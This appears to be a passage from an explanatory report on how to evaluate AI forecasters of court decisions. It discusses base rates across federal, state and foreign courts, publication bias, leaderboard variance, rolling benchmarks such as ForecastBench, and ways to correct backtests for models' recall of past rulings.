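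A case can become easier to predict late in the term, as the court publishes other opinions. Each justice usually writes about one majority opinion from each two-week sitting, so if eight justices have published theirs by June and one case remains, observers can guess who is writing it, and often who has won. A forecaster may fairly use this clue. But if the evaluator scores only the latest forecast and reports it as a prediction made at argument, the result will look far better than it should. The evaluator should keep every version and score each forecast date separately.

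Contests create another problem by rewarding bold forecasts. Suppose ten cases in a term all depend on whether the same two justices side with the president, and the chance of that is 50%. An honest forecaster says 50% in each case and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who says 95% in all ten scores either 0.0025 or 0.9025. Over many such terms, the gambler's average is about 0.45, much worse than the honest forecaster's, but in any single term the gambler has an even chance of topping the leaderboard. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends testing over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess can't decide the ranking.

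### Other courts as a source of cases

An evaluator could measure a model's skill in months by using appeals from the regional federal appeals courts, because these courts decide far more cases than the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court decided 68 argued cases in each of the 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026). The regional courts decided 24,318 appeals on the merits in the year to September 2025, counting joined appeals once, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*. At the national reversal rate of 7.9%, they reverse about 1,900 decisions a year, which is more than the total number of cases the Supreme Court decides in 25 terms.

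However, the appeals differ from Supreme Court cases in ways that affect the design. Only 23.8% of them had an oral argument, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-10*, so most can be forecast only from the briefs. The share was 50.8% in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, and 9.7% in the neighbouring Third. A test limited to argued appeals would therefore draw about 21% of its cases from the Second Circuit, which decides only about 10% of all appeals. Appeal filings also cost money to download from the federal courts' records system, whereas Supreme Court briefs are free.

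The other difficulty is that data sets of published opinions omit most decisions, and the published ones are probably not typical. Judges marked 85.9% of the year's decisions "unpublished", which means that they don't bind later courts. Many of these rulings are still online, but *Is Unpublished Unequal?* (Brown, Ford and colleagues, 2022) notes that they typically contain abbreviated reasoning. In an invented example, a court decides 1,000 appeals and reverses in 80. It publishes half of the reversals, because overturning a judge usually takes some explaining, and 11% of the affirmances. The published set then contains 40 reversals and about 101 affirmances, so its reversal rate is 28%, compared with 8% for all the court's cases. An evaluator can avoid this bias by building the case list from the docket before the rulings, when nobody knows which ones the court will publish.

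Base rates vary within the appeals courts too. U.S. Courts' *Table B-5* gives the First Circuit's reversal rate as 14.4%, nearly twice the national figure. The Federal Circuit fully affirmed 65% of the district-court rulings it reviewed in 2024 but 84% of those from the patent office, according to Patently-O's *Federal Circuit Decisions* (2025). About 57% of the documents that ended its regular appeals were decisions on the merits. Most of the rest were dismissals, including voluntary ones, so a test that starts when a party files the appeal needs a rule for cases that end without a decision on the merits.

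State supreme courts are closer to the US Supreme Court in size and often in how they choose cases. The Texas Supreme Court reversed in 72.3% of the argued cases it decided in its 2024–25 term, according to Texas Lawbook, and in 75.8% the following term. A forecaster who expected both the US and Texas supreme courts to reverse about 73% of the time would have done well. But that forecast wouldn't work in every state. Montana has no intermediate appeals court, so its supreme court has to hear routine appeals as well as difficult ones, and it probably affirms much more often.

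Courts abroad can add cases if they publish documents before they rule. The European Court of Human Rights does this through its communicated cases, but forecasts could take years to score. Its questions also differ, since it decides whether a state violated a person's rights and doesn't review lower courts' judgments as American appeals courts do. Kapoor and colleagues warn that differences between jurisdictions leave little usable data for any one of them. Good results on the European court's cases would therefore be weak evidence that a model can predict American rulings.

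Pooling cases from different courts can make an unskilled forecaster look skilled. Suppose an evaluator combines 56 Supreme Court cases, 41 of them reversals, with 560 federal appeals, 56 of them reversals. The pooled reversal rate is 15.7%, and a constant forecast at that rate has a Brier score of 0.133. A forecaster who knows nothing about a case except which court is hearing it can say 73% for every Supreme Court case and 10% for every appeal, and score 0.100. That is a skill score of 0.25, about the same as Stiglitz's model achieved on votes. The evaluator should compare each forecast with the base rate of its own court, and with the rate for that type of appeal where there are enough cases, before averaging.

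### A benchmark that renews its questions

Prospective tests of general forecasting can run continuously. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a set of 1,000 questions that a program regularly replaces, none of which has a known answer when a model submits its forecasts. The set combines "market" questions from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus with "dataset" questions, which the program creates by filling in templates from sources such as share prices and conflict statistics.

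The cycle works like this:

1. Every night the program collects new questions and the answers to old ones, according to Epoch AI.
2. It draws a fresh round of questions at regular intervals, and each model submits its probabilities.
3. A model enters a preliminary ranking once at least 225 of its dataset questions have settled, typically after about ten days.
4. It enters the main ranking 50 days after it submitted its forecasts.

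The two waiting times, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, are a compromise between speed and reliability. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary list, but by April only one still did, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the drop shows how an early lead can fade as more questions settle. By July, several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters on the main ranking.

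A benchmark can add new questions and still rely on old human forecasts. The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, on different questions, so the organisers adjust statistically for difficulty to compare them with today's models. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. A court benchmark would have the same problem if it compared a 2027 model with the FantasySCOTUS crowd of 2024.

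*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 data sets of dated questions and found that the older an evaluation was, the worse it predicted a model's performance on new material. On a set of programming problems, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled when the evaluation was 12 months old rather than one month old.

A court version of ForecastBench could open a question when a court schedules an argument, take one forecast before the hearing and one after it, and close the question when the court rules. If it used only Supreme Court cases, the ranking would barely move for months and then change abruptly in June. The regional appeals courts would provide a steadier supply. They decide about 110 argued appeals a week, so after an initial wait for the first rulings, 225 new results would arrive roughly every two weeks. At the national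 reversal rate, only about 18 of those would be reversals, so it would take several rounds to learn whether a model could predict them.

### When to trust a backtest's ranking

Prospective tests are too slow for most development. A team that wants to know whether to give a model the full briefs or only summaries, or which of 50 prompts works best, can't wait a term for each answer. A backtest on a thousand old cases takes hours, and the team can rerun it after fixing a mistake. The scores will be too good, but the team may need only the ranking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* accepts that some leaks might not change the rankings, but points out that systems can exploit the same leak to different degrees.

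Rankings are most reliable when the competing methods use the same model and the same source documents, because the model's memory of the outcomes is then the same for each method. Recall can still distort the ranking if one method uses full briefs and another uses summaries of them. Full briefs contain more details that could trigger recall of a famous case, so the full-brief method might score higher for that reason. The team can check by repeating the comparison on a few dozen cases decided after the model's release. If summaries do better on those cases, the backtest ranking was probably wrong.

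Comparing different models is riskier because the one with the later cutoff has seen more of the answers. Zhang and Stadie propose correcting for this with a control, a second model that can't have seen any of the outcomes in the test. The calculation compares how each model's Brier score changes from the older questions to the newer ones:

Inflation = (change in the tested model's score) − (change in the control's score)

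In an invented example, the tested model scores 0.15 on cases from before its cutoff and 0.21 on later ones, a change of 0.06. The control's score changes by 0.03, from 0.20 to 0.23, only because its background knowledge is going out of date. Subtracting the control's change from the tested model's gives an estimated inflation of 0.03, so the tested model's corrected score on the older cases is 0.18.

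Zhang and Stadie applied this to five models whose scores on older questions looked inflated. With GPT-5 as the control, no model showed statistically significant inflation, although the test could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. The estimates depend heavily on the control. With the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimated inflation for their main model rose to 0.055, because a weak model benefits less from recent knowledge and so its accuracy falls less as its knowledge goes out of date. There are too few Supreme Court cases to make this correction precisely, but a large set of federal appeals might be enough.

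The most direct check is whether the same methods rank highest in a live test. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that several methods' scores on past questions were consistent with their live scores on FutureX, a benchmark with new questions every week. That is encouraging, but the comparison used a single week in May 2026, and weekly results vary. The paper's own system finished fourth, second, first and sixth in four live rounds.

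Recording evidence as it appears makes later backtests much better. Tao and colleagues replay their stored search results to each model in order, so every model receives what was available on a given day. An evaluator could do the same with this term's briefs, transcripts and news coverage. The archive would keep out later web pages, but a model released in 2028 could still have learned the rulings in training. For this reason, Tao and colleagues test a model only on questions that opened after its release.

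A team can therefore use old cases to choose a method and new cases to measure it. If it tries 50 prompts on a thousand old cases, it can register the best-scoring one for the next term and report its score on the new cases, whatever it is.
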